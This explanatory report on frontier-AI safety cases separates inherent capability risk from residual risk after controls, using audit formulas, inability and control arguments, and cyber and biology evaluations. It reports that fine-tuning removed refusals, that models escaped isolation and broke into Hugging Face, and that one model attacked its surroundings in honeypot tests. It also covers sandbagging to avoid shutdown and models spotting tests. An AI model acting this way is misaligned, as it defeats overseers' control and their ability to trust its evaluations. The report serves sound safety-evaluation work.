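# Separating inherent capability risk from residual risk after controls in AI safety cases

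## What a safety case claims, and the two risks it must keep apart

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases, and since about 2024 researchers and companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. AI safety cases usually help decide whether a developer may train a model, let its own staff use it, or release it to the public.

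A developer may argue that a model is safe enough because it is too weak to do serious harm, or because controls limit the risk from a model that could. Inherent risk is the risk the model would pose without a stated set of those controls. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place, including the chance that they fail. A reviewer who sees only the residual risk cannot tell whether it is low because the model is weak or because the controls are effective.

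### The parts of a safety case

Formal safety case practice began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define "safe enough." In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They expect early cases to rely on something easier to measure, such as whether the model stays below a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger controls.

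Arguments connect the objectives to the evidence. The writer splits each objective into smaller claims that together imply it. A reviewer then has to check whether the smaller claims do imply the objective and whether the evidence supports each of them. Writers sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues object to a template for cyber risk from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which evidence sits directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Evidence can be almost anything observable that bears on a claim, including test results, expert consultations, and forecasts of how far a model will improve after release.

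Scope is the range of conditions under which the argument holds. It covers the system, the people who can access it and the controls around it. A control is any measure outside the model's capabilities that makes harm less likely or less severe. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the scope includes an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. It also includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. Because the list of controls is part of the scope, a developer who drops one must also make a different case, even if the model has not changed.

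The developer bears the burden of proof throughout, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Whether safety cases work is less settled than their wide use suggests. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think the method is effective, but concede that there is little empirical evidence for it and that critics say it gives false assurance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and as harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

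Feakins and colleagues complain that writers of AI safety cases tend to start from a finished model and argue that testers found nothing wrong with it. Aerospace engineers instead argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and flight tests are one step among many. The difference matters because developers can lower inherent risk during training, for instance by changing it so that the model learns less about chemical and biological weapons. A safety case written just before release can only report the results of that training.

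### Where the two terms come from

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and residual risk as the risk "remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". Under the guide, designers should first make the product itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to users. The guide recommends this order because protection built into a product tends to last, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed.

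An incapable model resembles the safe design, and a model with safeguards resembles the machine with a guard. The parallel is imperfect because a blunt blade stays blunt, while users can give a released model better tools, or train it further if they have a copy. The guide also counts safe design as a risk reduction measure, so its residual risk is what remains after both design changes and guards. In an AI safety case, however, training that removes an ability lowers the inherent risk, because the ability is no longer there to control.

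"Residual risk" has no fixed meaning until someone lists the controls. Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user has added more. The same distinction applies in AI when a company builds a product on another company's model and adds its own filter. Even within one developer, a model can have three residual risks in a year because the controls change with each stage of use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolated test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse at scale once the public has it.

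Financial auditors supply the arithmetic. AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* gives their formula as a multiplication:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the audit risk standard from the US board that oversees auditors, defines three risks but does not give the formula that multiplies them. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item in the accounts is to material error or fraud, before considering the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls will neither prevent the misstatement nor catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it. Multiplying made-up values of 50%, 20% and 10% gives a 1% chance that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong.

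Auditing provides a rule about evidence in addition to the multiplication. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who wants to rely on a company's controls, and so set control risk below its maximum, needs evidence from tests of those controls. The same rule applies unchanged to AI, so a safety case should not count a control as reducing risk unless the control has been tested.

Detection risk is harder to apply to AI. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor signs a wrong opinion, not the chance that the accounts are wrong, so its AI counterpart is the chance that a reviewer approves a flawed safety case. Monitoring that catches a model's misconduct belongs with the controls. The audit formula also has no term for the size of the harm, so the ISO/IEC definition is the better guide on that point.

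### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model can do when it is set up and prompted to do its best. Propensity is what it tends to do when nobody steers it toward a particular behavior. Neither amounts to a risk on its own. A model that can write working attack code, on a machine with no network connection and no ill-intentioned users, has a dangerous capability but few ways to hurt anyone. A model that constantly tries to get around its instructions but always fails has a bad propensity, but the risk of a catastrophe is still small. When a person misuses a model, the person's intentions play the role that propensity plays when the model acts on its own.

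OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separates inherent risk from residual risk fairly well. Its risk tiers mostly describe abilities. At the top tier for cyber offense, a model with tools can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI judges residual risk separately, by the scale and probability of harm and by whether its safeguards are sufficient, so a model can reach the top tier and still go on sale. The tiers for loss of control work the same way. One example of a second-tier ability is exploiting gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", which leaves open the model's propensity to exploit them.

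Capability and propensity also need different evidence. A single success proves a capability, but a failure may only show that the testers did not try hard enough. This is why OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. To measure propensity, testers need to put the model in many realistic situations and count how often it misbehaves. The rate they find holds only to the extent that real use resembles the tests.

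### Four types of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument a developer can make that a model will not cause a catastrophe, and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service says it is safe (deference).

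An **inability** argument concerns only inherent risk. The developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it with every restriction removed. Testers list the strategies that a user or the model might follow, design harmless "proxy tasks" that the model would have to manage to carry them out, then train the model on those tasks and see whether it still fails. If it does, the developer must also argue that the training would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the model will not acquire it later, and that real attackers would not be much better than the testers at thinking of strategies. Clymer and colleagues rate such tests as practical and potentially very strong evidence, but they see a weakness in that a model able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the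 dangerous abilities too.

**Control** arguments concern residual risk. The developer accepts that the model could do harm without restrictions, but claims that neither the model nor its users can evade them. This is itself an inability claim, though a narrower one. The argument assumes that the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are secure, because a thief who copied them could run the model without controls. It deliberately does not rely on good propensities, so testers assume that some users and some models will pursue the most effective harmful strategy available to them. A more capable model threatens a control argument in two ways, because it could do more harm if the controls failed and would make attempts to evade them more likely to succeed.

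**Trustworthiness** is an argument from propensity, and it is the hardest to assign to inherent or residual risk. The developer shows that the model behaved as intended across a wide range of tests and argues that it will continue to do so. Clymer and colleagues list several ways this argument can fail. Users may put far more effort into breaking the model than the testers did, a rare untested input may trigger terrible behavior, or the model may be faking good conduct until it has an opportunity to misbehave. If the harm is one the model would initiate itself, a good propensity lowers the inherent risk. If the concern is that someone will ask for help with a weapon, the model's trained habit of refusing is a control against misuse, and its effect belongs in the residual risk. Clymer and colleagues put resistance to such requests under trustworthiness. A writer who follows them has to say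 whether refusal training is counted in the inherent or the residual risk, to avoid crediting it in both.

**Deference** arguments can address either risk. The developer relies on the judgment of an AI advisor at least as credible as human experts. The advisor might judge that a model lacks some ability, which bears on inherent risk, or that the monitoring works, which bears on residual risk. In both cases, someone must first argue that the advisor is trustworthy. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought AI systems fell far short of that standard.

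They expected developers to move through the four in this order as models grew stronger, and the first move has already happened for cyber risk. AISI wrote in 2024 that arguments from capability tests were enough for the most severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time lacked the necessary abilities. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* presented a cyber template meant for some of those models. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer with such a model cannot make an inability argument about cyberattacks, so OpenAI's case for release has to rest on the safeguards.

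### The basic formula

Putting the auditors' multiplication together with the ISO/IEC definition of risk gives a formula for a whole safety case:

**residual risk = the sum, over all harm scenarios, of (frequency without controls × probability that the controls fail in that scenario × severity)**

In symbols, R = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ, where i runs over the scenarios. Setting every pᵢ to 1, as if no control ever worked, gives the inherent risk, Σ fᵢ × sᵢ.

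A *harm scenario* is one route to one kind of harm, such as an unskilled criminal using the model to break into a hospital's network. The sum covers only the scenarios somebody thought of, so any scenario left out counts as zero.

*Frequency without controls* (f) is how many times a year the scenario would end in harm if the controls were absent. For misuse, it is the number of people who would try, multiplied by the chance that the model's help would enable them to succeed. For harm that the model starts itself, it is the number of opportunities, multiplied by the chance that the model would take one and the chance that it would succeed. Capability and propensity therefore both affect f. Incidents counted in a system that already has its controls running reflect f × p, not f, so a writer who uses that count as f and multiplies by p again credits the controls twice.

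*Probability that the controls fail* is the chance that none of the stated controls stops the scenario once it is under way. Each scenario needs its own value, because a filter that blocks a novice's question about pathogens won't stop a model from tampering with its own activity logs. Multiplying the failure rates of the individual controls gives this probability only if the failures are independent.

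*Severity* is the size of the harm, in lives or money, if the scenario plays out in full. Some controls limit the harm rather than prevent it. For example, monitoring may cut off an intruder after an hour instead of a month. The simplest way to account for this is to treat "caught late" and "never caught" as two scenarios with different severities.

For catastrophes, writers often use severity as a cut-off instead. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative objective covers any event with 1,000 deaths or more, so a developer would add up f × p over such scenarios and compare the total with one in ten million a year. (At such low values, yearly frequency and yearly probability are practically equal.) The cut-off avoids an awkward feature of the full sum, which gives one disaster with 1,000 deaths the same weight as 1,000 accidents with one death each.

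### Two systems with the same rating

Suppose two AI systems could each attempt the same attack, which would cost $10 million each time it succeeded. The first is bad at such attacks and has no controls. The second is good at them and has controls that fail one time in a hundred. These figures are invented.

| | Incapable system | Guarded system |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year without controls | 0.02 | 2 |
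| Probability that the controls fail | 1 (none credited) | 0.01 |
| Expected loss per year | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss if testers had missed an ability (frequency is really 2) | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Loss if someone finds a reliable way past the controls | $200,000 | $20 million |

Both systems get the same rating, and either can turn out to be a hundred times worse than rated, but a different event would cause this for each system.

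A discovery about the model can overturn the incapable system's rating. For example, a user might build better scaffolding, or further training might bring out an ability that the testers missed. To guard against this, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, in which the developer also tests easier versions of the dangerous task and shows that the model fails even on versions much easier than the real one. If developers keep measuring, a shrinking margin can give them some warning. Theft of the weights leaves the rating largely unchanged, provided that the tests allowed for whatever further training a thief could afford.

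Most new evidence about the guarded system's capability would not change its rating, because the estimate already assumes a dangerous model. An exception would be evidence that the model had become better at evading its controls. The rating falls when the controls fail, as when someone finds a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards), switches off monitoring or steals the weights, or when the model escapes from an isolated environment. Any of these can happen overnight. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during cybersecurity tests run with reduced safeguards, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

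The remedies also differ. A developer can often patch a filter and restore the old value of p. But once people know how to elicit an ability from a model, only retraining could remove that ability, and the developer has to rebuild the safety case around controls it may not yet have.

A safety case should therefore name the event that would invalidate it, and OpenAI's rules include a version of this requirement. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's written justification for accepting a risk includes the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Its September 2026 training guidelines go further, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent. If anyone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, a plan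 to pause every affected training run takes effect immediately.

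## Estimating what the model could do without controls

An estimate of inherent risk depends on which controls the writer leaves out, what the model can do without them, and how much harm that ability would cause. Most published evidence concerns what the model can do. Developers often do not state which controls they left out, and few experiments connect test scores to real-world harm.

### Choosing which controls to leave out

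"Without controls" can describe several situations. A developer might leave out only the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or also the filters, monitoring, access limits and security around the weights.

| Control treated as absent | Situation the estimate then describes |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | A user has a working jailbreak, or has retrained the model to comply |
| Input and output filters | A user words requests so that the filters miss them, or the developer has turned the filters off for a trusted customer |
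| Monitoring | Nobody notices or interrupts a harmful task while it runs |
| Access limits | Anyone can use the model, with any tools and network connections they like |
| Security of the weights | A thief runs a copy outside the developer's filters, monitoring and access limits, and can train away its refusals |

Some specialists in enterprise risk management object to estimating inherent risk, because a world with no controls has never existed. A bank without locks, passwords or bookkeeping would fail before it produced any loss data. An estimate of its inherent risk is therefore a guess, and two analysts who imagine removing different controls will reach different answers.

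Naming the baseline answers most of this objection. Two analysts who both exclude refusal training and filters but keep the locks on the data center are estimating the same quantity and can compare their answers. The objection is also weaker for AI than for banks, since a developer can build a model without some of its safeguards and test it. Customers already use partly unrestricted versions. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI offered vetted cyber defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol when many of them were facing high refusal rates. The objection still partly applies to monitoring and access limits, because nobody can observe a world in which everyone has unmonitored access to a frontier model.

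The right baseline also depends on the harm. For misuse, the writer should leave out refusals and filters. For harm that the model starts itself, the writer should leave out monitoring and containment but keep the model's training, which shapes how likely it is to cause such harm. OpenAI used a baseline of this kind after its models broke into Hugging Face. Its "honeypot" tests gave a model a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never tried. Testing a version of Astra retrained to obey every request would have revealed little about Astra's own tendencies. OpenAI cautions that these figures describe behavior under test conditions, not in normal use, but an estimate of inherent risk depends on how the model behaves without the safeguards.

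Defenses run by other people, such as a company's security staff, normally stay in the estimate because they exist whatever the AI developer does. A tester who leaves them out for convenience should list them too.

### Models that do not refuse

A test of dangerous ability can't measure that ability if the model refuses to take it. Testers therefore want a *helpful-only* model, a version that complies with every request it can fulfill. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the common name "pre-mitigation model" for such a version, and defines it as one that refuses nothing and is at least about as capable as the released model on uncontroversial work.

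Developers often have no copy of the model from just before they added the safeguards, because they may train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests in the same process. They then have to make a helpful-only version specially for the tests.

Bowen and colleagues showed that very little training can remove most of a model's refusals. They trained several of Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights are public, on 55 harmful requests paired with detailed answers. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused 99% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Afterwards it refused none, while its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry fell only from 54% to 52%. The 70-billion-parameter version went from refusing 85% of the AdvBench requests to refusing 6%, and its chemistry score stayed at 64%.

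The refusals had hidden knowledge that was still in the model. Any user with modest skills can remove the refusals from a model with public weights, so a safety case for an open release should give refusal training very little credit.

Helpful-only models also vary in how often they refuse requests. After the same treatment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 still refused 21% of a set of open-ended chemistry questions. Capability tests usually score a refusal as a failure, so leftover refusals make a model look weaker than it is. A developer should therefore report how often its helpful-only version refuses. Bowen and colleagues criticize Anthropic for testing "low-refusal" versions without defining the term, and Meta for describing models as tested "without guardrails" when they still refused some requests.

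Making a helpful-only version of the model creates a new risk, because a thief or a disgruntled employee could misuse it. Bowen and colleagues accept this objection but think strict security and restricted access can deal with it.

### Measuring capability and refusal together

Testing the helpful-only version addresses inherent risk, while testing the released version shows how well the safeguards work against the attacks that the testers tried. Bowen and colleagues want developers to report both results because each combination calls for a different decision. The table gives their advice for models offered through an API (which lets customers use a model while it stays on the developer's computers) and for models with public weights.

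| | Strong refusal | Weak refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to offer through an API, and to release openly | May be safe to deploy, but the developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe through a restricted API; the developer should keep the weights private and protect them from theft | Not safe to deploy in any form until the safeguards improve |

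A test of the released model alone cannot distinguish the two cases of strong refusal.

Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models from 2024. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the WMDP test. These questions are mild enough that the released models almost never refused them. To measure refusal, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. A second automated grader then judged whether each model had complied.

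| Model | Score on chemistry questions | Share of dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

If a score above 60% counts as dangerous, GPT-4o has the worst combination of score and compliance, and OpenAI should have strengthened its safeguards before any deployment. o1 might be safe behind an API if OpenAI protects the weights. The other two might be safe even with public weights. If the cut-off were 80%, all four would count as harmless, although GPT-4o's high compliance would still be a concern for OpenAI's next model.

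The scheme is more useful than these particular numbers, which Bowen and colleagues say are not definitive. The experiment doesn't show whether 60% or 80% is the right cut-off, and a multiple-choice score measures knowledge, not the ability to help someone build a weapon. The refusal figures also come from a small sample. Complying with five of 39 requests is compatible with a true compliance rate of about 6% to 27%.

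Bowen and colleagues defend testing both capability and refusal on the grounds that testing should inform plans as well as approvals. A safety case needs only one sound argument, so a developer who has shown that a model is incapable need not also show that it refuses, and the reverse. But refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for its successor, and capability tests on a well-guarded model show how bad a breach would be. The capability tests matter more for a safety case, because a developer who relies on safeguards has to show that they are reliable enough, and how reliable they must be depends on how much harm the model could do without them.

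### What developers report

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed the major developers' reports in early 2025, they found that few gave test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI came closest, with a detailed comparison for o1. Anthropic tested versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models with few refusals and reported whether they crossed set thresholds, but gave no results for the released versions. Google reported only on the released version of Gemini 1.5, but let customers fine-tune it on any data, which would make its safeguards trivial to remove. Meta's public account of its chemical, biological and nuclear tests on Llama 3.1 was one sentence that did not specify the version tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind of test. Outside evaluators, including AISI and the nonprofit METR, worked mostly with released versions.

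Practice has since improved in at least one respect. In December 2026, AISI published tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's own account of Astra, from September 2026, contains results with and without active safeguards, though a reader has to look closely to tell them apart. The capability scores are for the access OpenAI gives approved cyber defenders, not for the default product. The honeypot results come from tests with safeguards off or only observing. Astra's refusal of 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, measures one of the safeguards. A safety case that uses such numbers should also state the configuration in which they were measured.

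Regulators have moved toward requiring the comparison. The second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI called for a Model Report comparing the risk "with and without safety and security mitigations," along with separate tests of capability and propensity. Bowen and colleagues welcomed this but warned that later drafts might not keep it, so a developer preparing a Model Report should work from the adopted Code. The EU's AI Act does not require the comparison, but Article 92 lets the authorities evaluate a general-purpose model themselves, through an API or other technical means, including its source code. In California, SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required reasonable care against critical harms but would not have explicitly required both sets of results.

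### From a cyber risk to a test

Once the baseline is fixed, the writer has to turn a general worry into something testers can measure. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for an inability argument about cyberattacks. AISI presented the template that year for the models of the time.

The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues put it in words rather than as a probability because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test results to a numerical threshold. They divided cyberattacks into conventional and novel. Testers can list the conventional attacks and check the model against them. Because nobody has thought of the novel attacks yet, the developer promises to watch for new threats after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary.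 This part of an inability argument therefore already depends on controls.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes *risk models*, each naming an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities that could still cause serious harm, because an AI model without those abilities is unlikely to manage anything harder.

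This shortcut assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI systems. But an AI system may do badly at a beginner's task and well at an expert's, so a developer should also test some of the harder risk models. Once a system passes the easiest test, the shortcut no longer applies and the developer has to run the other tests.

Next, the developer chooses harmless proxy tasks. The example uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another whether it can exploit them. Each set has score levels matched to human attackers of different skill. The developer has to show that a non-expert using the model still scores at the non-expert level, below that of a "cybersecurity apprentice." To set those levels, someone has to measure how non-experts and apprentices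 do without the model, though volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals would.

Finally, the developer decides how to run the test. People can work through the challenges with the model's help, which shows how much the model helps a beginner. Alternatively, the model can attempt them as an agent, with or without some human guidance, which covers attackers who build an agent more capable than they are. The lowest-level claim in the argument is then specific, for example that the model scored below the apprentice level on a given set of challenges.

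At each step, Goemans and colleagues list *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might be false despite evidence that seems to support it. For example, governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the risk models may be incomplete. A developer in a hurry to launch has an incentive to choose tasks its model does badly on. An average score can hide a strong ability in one area. Outside review helps with some of these problems, but other claims remain unsupported assumptions, including that the developer has thought of every important reason a test could understate a model's ability.

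The template treats each claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues recognize as a weakness. They suggest that developers might attach probabilities instead. If an inability argument needs five independent claims and the developer is 90% confident in each, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. A false claim would leave the developer without a complete argument that the model is safe, though it would not prove that the model is dangerous.

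### Why a test score is only a lower bound

An attacker may get more out of a model than the testers did. The simplest reason is that the testers did not try hard enough, which Goemans and colleagues call "prosaic underelicitation." Prompts, tools, scaffolding and extra training can each raise a score dramatically. The effort needed depends on the risk model. Ordinary prompts may be enough to represent a beginner, but to represent a government's hackers, testers should use the best techniques available and keep refining them until no avoidable failures remain and further work brings little gain. Even then, a government may have private collections of software flaws to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that the model would not be dangerous even if it performed somewhat better in the real world than in testing.

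A model might also underperform on purpose (*sandbagging*), for instance to avoid being shut down or retrained. The main remedy is to train the model on examples of successful work and see whether its score jumps. This can fail if the examples show a method that does not suit the model, or if the model learns those examples without getting better at new ones. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that frontier models were capable of such deception, but a developer writing in 2026 would need new evidence to rely on that judgment.

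They also considered sandbagging less relevant to a case that covers only misuse. That seems to understate the problem with a model that can tell a test from real use. If it holds back only when it recognizes a test, a criminal may get help that the testers never saw, and the estimate of misuse risk will be too low. Recognizing tests is an even bigger problem when the tests measure propensity. Astra's perfect record in the honeypot tests is reassuring if Astra respected the restrictions, but a model that had spotted the trap could have produced the same record.

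Scores can also be too high. A score is a lower bound on ability only if the model could not have memorized the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that material about those flaws had been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

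A perfect score also cannot show how far the model's ability exceeds what the test measures. Harder tests are less likely to have this problem. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on another evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 140 challenges Astra did not solve can be used to measure improvement in the next model.

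### From capability to harm

Even an accurate capability score does not measure how often harm would occur. To estimate the risk of misuse, the writer of a safety case also needs to know how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success, which researchers can measure in a randomized trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The staff who judged the results did not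 know which participants had used AI.

The participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

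Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. On growing cells alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with more of its members reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial found no significant difference, but with so few successes it could not rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers afterwards pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the three central tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical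 single task of this type, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A writer could use such a multiplier in the formula for inherent risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 untrained people a year attempt a comparable project and 2% succeed with the internet alone, which is one success a year. A multiplier of 1.32 would add about one more success every three years. The top of the interval would add 1.35 successes a year, and the bottom would prevent 0.31. The trial narrows the multiplier to a fairly small range, so most of the remaining uncertainty is in the invented figures, especially the number of people who would try.

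The trial's conditions also limit where the multiplier applies. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain materials and put the whole process together, which could make the real project harder. Other conditions may have reduced the measured effect of AI. The participants were new to both the models and the biology, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People with more skill in biology or prompting might have gained more from AI.

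The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, but kept any refusal training they had. The trial is therefore closer to a test without filters than to one with helpful-only models.

The trial's largest limitation is its age. The last session was in August 2025, and more specialized biology systems were available by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. A developer could reasonably cite the trial as evidence that, in mid-2025, models with strong benchmark scores had not yet made beginners into competent virologists, but it is poor evidence about a model released in late 2026.

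### How inability arguments expire

This kind of evidence can become outdated quickly, as it did for cyber risk. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2024 rests on an inability argument. In 2026, developers of the strongest models became unable to make that argument for the most advanced cyberattacks.

AISI measures cyber ability partly with *ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. Dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, and suggested that the progress was not confined to one company.

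OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical" on its own scale. While Astra was still in testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical. On September 1, it announced that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. A model can qualify as Critical by exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Part of the evidence came from expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits.

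By late October, a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, also met the Critical threshold (Pogorelec, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*). A developer therefore cannot assume that only its most expensive model needs a new safety case.

On December 1, AISI published results for a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The agents' only objective was to gain administrative control of the network's research section, and they had to find their own route. This comes close to a direct test of the second way to qualify as Critical. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth.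 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, though they do not prove that the model always succeeds. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Costs this low would deter few criminals with unrestricted access to either model.

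For a safety case, the test conditions matter as much as the score. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right baseline for inherent risk, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. But the test network also lacked some defenses unrelated to OpenAI. Its computers had automated protection, but there was no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and entirely on-premises, unlike most modern ones.

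Zorz reports that AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could each also improve the models' results. The test therefore gives a lower bound on what the models can do to this network, but not on what they could do to one with a well-staffed defense. Staff who would notice an intruder within an hour might stop an attack that takes 15 hours.

A developer could cite GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to support a limited inability argument, that Sol as AISI set it up cannot break into a network like Zero Energy. AISI had disabled Sol's safeguards, so the failures reflect its ability and not its refusals. The argument would still need a margin for better tools, and it would not cover easier targets or later models.

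An estimate of inherent risk requires more than a Critical rating. AISI did not measure how much the two Astra models would help a human attacker. A success rate on one range also does not show how many people would attempt such attacks, how often real defenders would stop them, or how much damage the remaining attacks would do. A writer still has to estimate each of these before crediting any control with reducing the total risk.

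## Deciding how much risk reduction to credit to each control

After estimating inherent risk, the writer of a safety case has to decide how much each control reduces it. Chemical and oil companies make the same decision for tanks and pipelines using layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the failure rates of separate controls, but only after each control has met strict conditions. AI developers can use the same multiplication, but they may find it hard to meet the most important condition, which is that the controls are independent of one another.

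### Layers of protection analysis

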